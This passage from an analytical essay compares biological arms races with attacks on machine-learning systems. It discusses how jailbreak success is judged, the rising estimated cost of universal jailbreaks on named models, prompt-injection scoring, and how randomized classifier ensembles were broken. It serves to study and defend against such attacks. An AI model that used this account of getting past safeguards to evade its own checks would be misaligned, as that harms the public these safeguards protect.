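These tests measure carelessness and disobedience more than resistance to a determined attacker. The confirmation policy is an instruction that a fooled agent might ignore, and the reviewing model is another recognizer that someone could try to deceive. The general approach still helps, because an attacker who wants to steal money has to get past the payment limit as well as fool the agent.

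### What counts as a successful attack

It is easier to tell that a classifier has mistaken a cat for a dog than that a jailbreak has succeeded, because someone has to judge whether the model's answer is harmful. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) points out that even people find this difficult. A non-expert can't easily tell whether instructions for a weapon would work. It is also not obvious which inputs should count as attacks, since a model that only repeats harmful text supplied by the user has revealed nothing new.

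Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Such judges may count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it contains nothing dangerous. An attack that fools the safeguard may also fool the judge, which then records a successful attack as a failure. A defense that used the same judge to filter out harmful answers would get a perfect score, even if the judge missed many of them.

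Whether an attack counts as universal also depends on the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues distinguished a high-risk flaw from a universal jailbreak, which had to work on all eight questions. Other testers call an attack universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. An attack that worked on seven of the eight questions would be universal by that standard but not by Anthropic's.

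Prompt injections are easier to score because, as Zhan and colleagues note, a tester can check whether the agent carried out the attacker's instruction, such as a payment. A model that refuses everything is safe but useless, so testers also need to measure how much a defense reduces a model's usefulness. This remains hard in both cases because no single test covers all the things people do with a language model. Companies also change their systems without announcing it, which makes it hard to repeat an experiment and harder still to run a time-shift test.

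Rando and colleagues mention an opposing view, that jailbreaks may be a simpler problem than altered images, because an image classifier must still be able to label dogs, whereas a language model never needs to explain how to make a nerve agent. This argument works best for subjects with few harmless uses and is weaker for cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often ask the same questions.

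### The rising cost of a jailbreak

Because most systems fail eventually, testers have begun to measure how long they take to break. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak that got answers to forbidden biological questions from the first system, and more than seven hours to find one for the second, roughly a fortyfold increase.

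The comparison involves only two systems, and the tasks were not quite the same. The experts exploited a flaw that was already public in the first system but needed a new attack for the second. The institute also chose one of the best-defended subjects, and progress on others was slower. Xander Davies, who works at the institute, gives another example in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), in which breaking a system's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

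In data from a public contest, differences in language models' general ability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in their resistance to attacks. The institute attributes most of the variation to how much effort companies put into their defenses. It has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

Other testers have estimated what attacks cost. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. It estimated that an attacker with its automated tools could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 by spending $58, and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro by spending less than $300. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one in the same way would cost more than $14,000.

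These prices assume an attacker with little skill, and FAR.AI held back some of the attacks it knew, so experts may do much better even where the price is high. Penligent, a security vendor, reports that the UK institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed those it learned about, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

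### Whether a high price is a stable endpoint

A rise in the effort needed to break a safeguard is not by itself a stable endpoint, since attackers and defenders may both still gain by changing strategy. The UK institute broke both systems it tested, so a record of only successes and failures would have shown no change, even though the effort required rose fortyfold.

The effort needed to bypass safeguards can also fall again. The first person to discover a jailbreak may need hours of expert work, but once it is public, anyone can use it with little effort until the developer fixes the system. Developers therefore have to keep testing and retraining their models to keep attacks difficult. They cannot fix copies of a model whose weights are public, and people who have the weights can easily remove its trained refusals or switch off its filters.

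An attacker who finds one model too expensive can try another. If two models could give equally useful help with a crime, raising the price of the better-defended one from $14,000 to $140,000 would make little difference while the other cost $58. A higher price gives more protection when only the best-defended models have the dangerous ability.

An arms race could stop escalating even though jailbreaks exist, if finding one took more effort than it was worth to any attacker and further defense cost more than it saved. None of these tests measured what a successful attack is worth, so they can't show whether any system has reached that point. The UK institute expects safeguards to delay misuse rather than prevent all of it. Weaker and cheaper models eventually acquire the same abilities, but the delay gives governments and companies an "adaptation buffer" to prepare.

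## Why some of these contests settle and others continue

These contests differ in how harmful failure is, how fast each side adapts, which side acts last, and whether all the defenders make the same mistakes. In the table, "last to act" refers to a single encounter. A drongo inspects an egg after the cuckoo has laid it, whereas someone who attacks a published network acts after its designers have finished.

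| Contest | Outcome so far | Cost of failure | Speed of adaptation | Last to act | Variation among defenders | What the defender can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host birds and cuckoos | Probably cycles in egg color | Host: often the whole brood. Cuckoo: one egg | Both: many generations | Host | High, because females lay different eggs | Its eggs, and how strictly it rejects others |
| Birds and hoverflies | Probably a balance | Bird: a sting or a missed meal. Fly: its life | Birds: days or weeks of learning. Flies: many generations | Bird | Moderate, from species and experience | What it notices and attacks, but not the wasps |
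| Blue jays and digital moths | A balance with fixed forms; unclear once the moths could evolve | Jay: time or a missed meal. Moth: its life | Jays: within a session. Moths: one generation a day | Jay | Low, with four to six birds | What it searches for |
| Bacteria and phages | Escalation, then cycles | Bacterium: its life. Phage: no offspring | Both: days | Neither | High, because bacteria carry different resistances | Its surface molecules, often at a cost to growth |
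| KataGo and its adversaries | No stable endpoint after nine rounds | Either side: a lost game | Both: a new round of training | Adversary | None among copies | Its training and depth of search |
| Image classifiers and attackers | Most re-tested defenses fail; adversarial training improves slowly | Classifier: depends on its use. Attacker: some computing time | Classifier: retraining. Attacker: a new search for each image | Attacker | None among copies | Its network, but not the objects it sorts |
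| Language-model safeguards and attackers | Attacks still succeed, but some now cost far more | Users or the public: possible harm. Attacker: a failed attempt | Developer: days or weeks. Attacker: minutes to days | Attacker, until the next repair | None among copies, some between companies | Training, filters and an agent's permissions |

No single column of the table explains why some contests settle and others continue. For example, birds act last against both cuckoos and hoverflies, but their contest with cuckoos probably cycles, while the one with hoverflies probably settles.

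The drawbacks of escalating explain part of the difference. Queller and Strassmann note that escalation can continue without limit in mathematical models, but can stop when the models include the fitness each side loses by escalating. Such losses helped turn the bacteria's escalation into cycles, but a developer can keep training a classifier against old attacks for little more than the price of the computing time. This removes one cause of cycles, although making a classifier robust still leads it to make more mistakes on ordinary images.

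Acting last can also decide a contest. In Queller and Strassmann's example, an ant queen sets the initial ratio of sons to daughters through the eggs she lays. The workers then control how much the colony invests in each sex, so they can override her.

A defender may also seem secure only because it has not met a capable attacker. Birds on Guam had no recent history with snakes and had presumably lost defenses that took resources to maintain. The brown tree snake wiped out most of them after it reached the island.

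### A game with two detectors

Suppose a company can screen files with either of two detectors, and an attacker has two ways to disguise a malicious file. The table gives the probability that each attack evades each detector.

| | Attack a | Attack b |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Detector B | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If the attacker can see which detector the company is using, it can use attack a against A, which succeeds with probability 0.9, and attack b against B, which succeeds with probability 0.8. The company's best choice is B, and it can't reduce the attacker's probability of success below 0.8.

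Now suppose the company picks a detector at random for each file, choosing A with probability p. The attacker knows p but not which detector will examine the next file. The two attacks succeed with probabilities

a: 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

b: 0.1p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.7p.

Using A more often helps against attack b but hurts against attack a. At p = 3/7 both attacks succeed with probability 0.5, and any other value of p gives one of them a better chance of success. The attacker can guarantee a success probability of 0.5 by using each attack half the time.

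Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone. It is mixed because both sides randomize. The game has no pure equilibrium, in which each side would stick to a single choice. The mixed equilibrium is a stable endpoint even though half the attacks succeed.

Without randomization, the two sides would cycle. The attacker uses a against A, the company switches to B, the attacker switches to b, and the company returns to A. Attacks succeed 78 percent of the time on average if the company takes nine days to respond to each switch and the attacker takes one, but only 22 percent of the time if those response times are reversed. At the mixed equilibrium, responding faster doesn't help, because neither side can do better by switching.

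Randomizing helps less against an attacker who can keep trying. If the company makes a fresh random choice each time, an attacker who makes five attempts has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Randomizing also helps only if the detectors have different weaknesses. If a third attack evades each detector with probability 0.7, an attacker who always uses it will succeed 70 percent of the time, whatever the value of p.

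Egg signatures give a population of host birds a similar benefit without any bird randomizing.

### Equilibria for adversarial examples

Real attackers and defenders have enormous numbers of options, the attackers among altered images and the defenders among networks. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) examines whether this larger game has an equilibrium. In the paper's version, the attacker can change each input by a limited amount to move it across the boundary between two classes.

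A trivial pure equilibrium can exist if the attacker faces no penalty for pointless changes, meaning those that don't get an input across the defender's boundary. The attacker pushes every input toward the boundary as far as the rules allow, and the defender can't do better by moving the boundary. But pointless changes may take computing time or raise the risk of detection. With even a small penalty for them, the attacker moves only the inputs close enough to cross. The strips beside the boundary then contain mostly inputs that came from the other side, so the defender does better by swapping the labels there. The old attack is then no longer the best one. Pinot and colleagues proved that, with such a penalty, no pair of fixed strategies is an equilibrium.

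According to the theorem, no deterministic classifier can withstand every attack. Some deterministic classifiers can still be better than others. In the two-detector game, which also has no pure equilibrium, B is the better detector to use if the attacker can see which one is in use. The theorem also doesn't establish how many attacks must succeed, and certificates show that some images have no successful attack within a given distance.

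Pinot and colleagues also proved that a random mixture of classifiers can beat any single one. The defender usually uses the original classifier but sometimes, at random, uses a second one that is the best reply to the strongest attack on the first. On CIFAR-10, a mixture of two networks was 55 percent accurate under attack, compared with 42 percent for adversarial training alone. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 83 to 80 percent.

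The experimental gain did not last. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found a flaw in the attack used to test the mixture. The attack followed the gradient of the two networks' average loss. Suppose moving an image 0.9 units north would fool one network, moving it 0.9 units east would fool the other, and the attacker may move it 1 unit. Moving it straight north or straight east would fool one network, but the average gradient points northeast, which moves the image only 0.71 units in each direction and fools neither.

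Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack instead works on one network at a time and keeps a change if it doesn't raise the mixture's accuracy. On mixtures of small networks that they trained by the same method, the attack lowered robust accuracy from 61.1 to 40.7 percent. A single network with adversarial training scored 45.7 percent, so the best policy was to use that network every time. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes exact best replies, because the trained networks only approximate them.

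Pinot and colleagues left open whether an equilibrium exists when the attacker can randomize too. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues proved in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) that, under mild conditions, at least an approximate equilibrium always exists, in which neither side could gain more than a tiny amount by changing its strategy.

They illustrate the benefit of mixing with inputs on a line. Half the inputs belong to class −1 and sit at 0. The others belong to class +1 and sit at −1 or 1 in equal numbers. The attacker can move each input by up to 1. One classifier assigns class +1 to everything below −0.5, and another assigns it to everything above 0.5. Under attack, each classifier gets every input wrong. Choosing between them at random lowers the error rate to three quarters, because an input at 0 can move left to fool one classifier or right to fool the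 other, but not both. (A classifier that always answered −1 would do better still, with an error rate of one half, so this mixture is not the best possible defense.)

On CIFAR-10, Meunier and colleagues' mixtures were only a little over one percentage point more robust than a single adversarially trained network. Training two networks took about four times as long as training one, and training four took about twelve times as long.

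Defenders may not always need fresh random choices. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a way to fix many random draws in advance and take a vote of the resulting classifiers. The number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks. But a vote helps only if the random classifier is right more often than it is wrong, so it would not improve on 0.5 in the two-detector game.

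### Missing an equilibrium that exists

Even when an equilibrium exists, the two sides may never reach it. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies a classifier that adds up weighted clues. The game does not penalize the attacker for pointless changes. It has a pure equilibrium, in which the classifier ignores every clue that the attacker can cancel.

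Suppose a clue averages 0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by up to 0.02. If the classifier treats high values as evidence for a cat, the attacker lowers the clue to −0.01 for cats and raises it to 0.01 for dogs. If the defender retrains fully on these altered inputs, the classifier learns to treat high values as evidence for a dog. The attacker then shifts the clue the other way, to 0.03 for cats and −0.03 for dogs, and the next classifier returns to the original rule. At equilibrium, the attacker shifts the clue by only 0.01, which makes its average zero for both animals, so the defender has no reason to use it.

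Balcan and colleagues tested this on artificial data with one clue that was right 70 percent of the time and about 2,000 weak clues. Alternating between attack and retraining produced a classifier that was 100 percent accurate without an attack and 0 percent accurate with one. Training directly against the worst possible attack produced a classifier that was 70 percent accurate with or without an attack.

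Large updates seem to cause much of the problem. In a test that separated handwritten zeros from ones, the two methods were about equally robust when the defender made only one small update per round, but alternating training did much worse when the defender made more updates per round. The adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues used makes one small update after each attack, so it may largely avoid this problem.

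These results do not apply directly to the networks people use. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) points out that earlier studies of equilibria in adversarial training covered only toy models and players that do not change over time. *Metis AI* describes classification against adaptive opponents as "an ongoing game with no fixed equilibrium". Meunier and colleagues' theorem shows that this claim is too strong if the rules stay fixed, but it may still describe contests in which attackers can abandon small pixel changes and try something the defender never considered.

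### When a security race reaches a steady state

In a security race, both sides can also decide how much to invest. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models an attacker and a defender who each choose how much AI to use. The probability of a successful breach is

q = q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)].

Here q₀ is the probability before either side invests, d is the defender's investment, and s reflects how much useful information the defender has. As the attacker's investment a grows, attacks become stronger, so h rises from 1. The attacker also learns to evade existing defenses, so δ, the effectiveness of each unit of defense, falls.

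For example, if q₀ is 20 percent, a defense with δds = 3 lowers the probability of a breach to 5.9 percent. If the attacker then doubles h and halves δ, the probability rises to 16.7 percent. Defensive investment can at first encourage the attacker to invest more, because there is more defense to evade, but beyond some point it makes attacking less worthwhile.

Bono gives conditions under which the model has at most one equilibrium with both sides investing. The attacker must get diminishing returns from stronger attacks, and defenses must not lose their effectiveness too quickly. One acceptable pattern is

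δ = δ₀/(1 + βa),

where β measures how easily the attacker erodes the defense. When βa reaches 3, the defense keeps a quarter of its effectiveness. With exponential decline it would keep only 5 percent, and the model could have several equilibria. If there is exactly one equilibrium and both sides adjust gradually, they reach it from any starting point. Sudden large adjustments can overshoot, as in the two-detector cycle.

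Bono's proof of uniqueness has a gap because it lets the attacker anticipate the defender's response, whereas in a Nash equilibrium each side takes the other's choice as given. For the pattern above, the equilibrium is still unique under the standard definition.

If the attacker can easily erode defenses, both sides keep investing heavily in the steady state and many attacks still succeed. The steady state lasts only as long as the curves for h and δ stay the same. A new AI model or method of attack could change both, and the two sides would then move toward a different steady state. Bono does not estimate the curves from real attacks, so the model gives conditions for settling without showing that any actual race meets them.

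### Changing what the defender has to recognize

One objection to comparing birds with classifiers is that a drongo needs to recognize only her own eggs, and her lineage can evolve new egg markings, whereas the designer of a cat classifier can't give cats new markings. The drongo's task resembles authentication, in which a system checks for a mark that only the right person should be able to produce.

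The objection is sound for cuckoos but not for hoverflies. A bird that hunts hoverflies can't change the stripes of the wasps they mimic either, and the same signal-detection rule applies to birds and classifiers.

Some machine defenders can also use authentication. An email agent could accept instructions only if they carried its user's cryptographic signature, which a stranger could not produce by writing a more convincing message. This would be stronger than an egg signature, because a cuckoo's egg only has to be similar enough to the host's. But the agent would still have to read unsigned messages without obeying them, so ordinary software would need to enforce the rule. Authentication would not stop most jailbreaks, because the harmful request comes from the real user.

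### Copies with the same weaknesses

An egg that fools one drongo will fail with most others, but an image that fools a network also works on every identical copy, so its value to an attacker grows with the number of copies. If finding the image costs $14,000 and it works on 1,000 copies, the attacker breaks even by gaining $14 from each.

Using several different networks may not prevent these attacks. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three networks that another team had trained to have different weaknesses. Each was about 87 percent accurate on images designed to fool one of the others, but failed completely on images designed to fool itself. If every attack worked on only one network, choosing among the three at random should have given an accuracy of about 58 percent. Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack lowered it to 14.9 percent by finding changes that fooled several networks at once.

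A cuckoo's egg can't be both plain white and heavily blotched, so matching one host's signature means failing to match another's. An altered image, however, has thousands of pixel values, and the changes that fool one network need not interfere with those that fool another. Variety therefore protects defenders best when the attacks that work on them are incompatible.

The best reply to this objection is that identical copies can also share repairs. Once a developer finds an attack on one copy, it can update all the copies it controls, whereas a drongo that detects a cuckoo's egg does not make her neighbors better at detecting them. Bono's model includes a related benefit. Suppose a company must divide its capacity to analyze threats equally among ten systems. Before either side invests, the attacker's advantage, measured as the effect of a unit of attack relative to that of a unit of defense,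 is ten times what it would be with one system. If everything the company learns from one system helps protect the others, this tenfold increase disappears. If half of it carries over, the advantage is 1.8 times what it would be with one system.

Bono argues that separate organizations share too little of this information, because the one that shares bears the burden while others get much of the benefit. They may also spend too much on private defenses that only send the attacker to someone else. Bono reasons about these effects informally and does not derive them from the model.

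Individual brains are also partly alike, since Veerabadran and colleagues' images influenced separate groups of people in similar ways. The difference between hosts and copied networks is therefore partly one of degree, but no animal attacker can practice on an exact copy of its victim's brain.

### Planning and mutation

An attacker can study a defense, practice in private and release only an attack that works. A cuckoo lineage, by contrast, produces variants without foresight, and those that fail leave no young. *Metis AI* cites work by Biggio and Roli that describes attackers' adaptation as intelligent and targeted rather than random drift.

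Natural selection keeps the variants that work, so it also differs from random drift, and it can test many variants at once. Queller and Strassmann count large populations and short generations among pathogens' main advantages over their hosts. They also describe an experiment in which bacteria living with a phage evolved a higher mutation rate, which shows that populations can even become better at producing variants. Machine attackers do not always need a plan either, because random changes are enough to break some defenses that hide their gradients.

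Defenders can plan and learn too. The vertebrate immune system changes its response within an animal's lifetime and remembers past infections. Queller and Strassmann add that people have largely defeated their predators with guns, traps and poisons, which spread by learning much faster than predators could evolve. Pathogens and pests have been harder to defeat because they evolve resistance to drugs and pesticides. Developers also test their own systems by attacking them.

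A contest that looks settled in nature may be stable only against small changes, and a planner could reopen it. Suppose a hoverfly would be much safer with two changes to its pattern, but either change alone would make it more conspicuous. If each mutation occurs once in a million births, both arise together about once in a trillion. Selection removes flies with only one, so the population may stay as it is for a very long time. A person designing the disguise could make both changes at once.

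A Nash equilibrium is a stricter standard, because no player can gain by switching alone to any other strategy the rules allow, however the player finds it. A robustness certificate also holds against attackers who plan ahead, but only for perturbations within its radius.

### Conclusions that do not need the analogy

The calculations for the two detectors do not depend on research on cuckoos. Secretly randomizing among defenses helps when they have different weaknesses, and whichever side acts last has an advantage if it can see the opponent's choice. Researchers can also use a time-shift test to study any contest where they can save old versions of both sides.

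Whether defense is inherently harder than attack depends on how the defenses are arranged. *Metis AI* repeats a familiar argument from computer security, that a defender must protect every point while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Queller and Strassmann argue nearly the opposite about disease, that a pathogen must get past all of its host's defenses. Suppose a defender has five safeguards and an attacker has a 10 percent chance of beating each, independently of the others. If each safeguard protects a separate entrance, the attacker gets through at least one 41 percent of the time. If all five protect the same entrance, one behind another, the attacker gets through once in 100,000 attempts. The defender gains less from layering safeguards this way if one trick works on several of them, as it did on the three networks.

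Other predictions do depend on biology. The arguments that egg colors should cycle and that hoverflies should stay imperfect mimics do not apply to a developer who can store every past attack or an attacker who can keep improving an image with almost no effort. To predict cycles or lasting imperfection in machine security, researchers would need evidence that discarding old defenses frees enough resources to be worthwhile, or that improving an attack takes more effort than the gain justifies.
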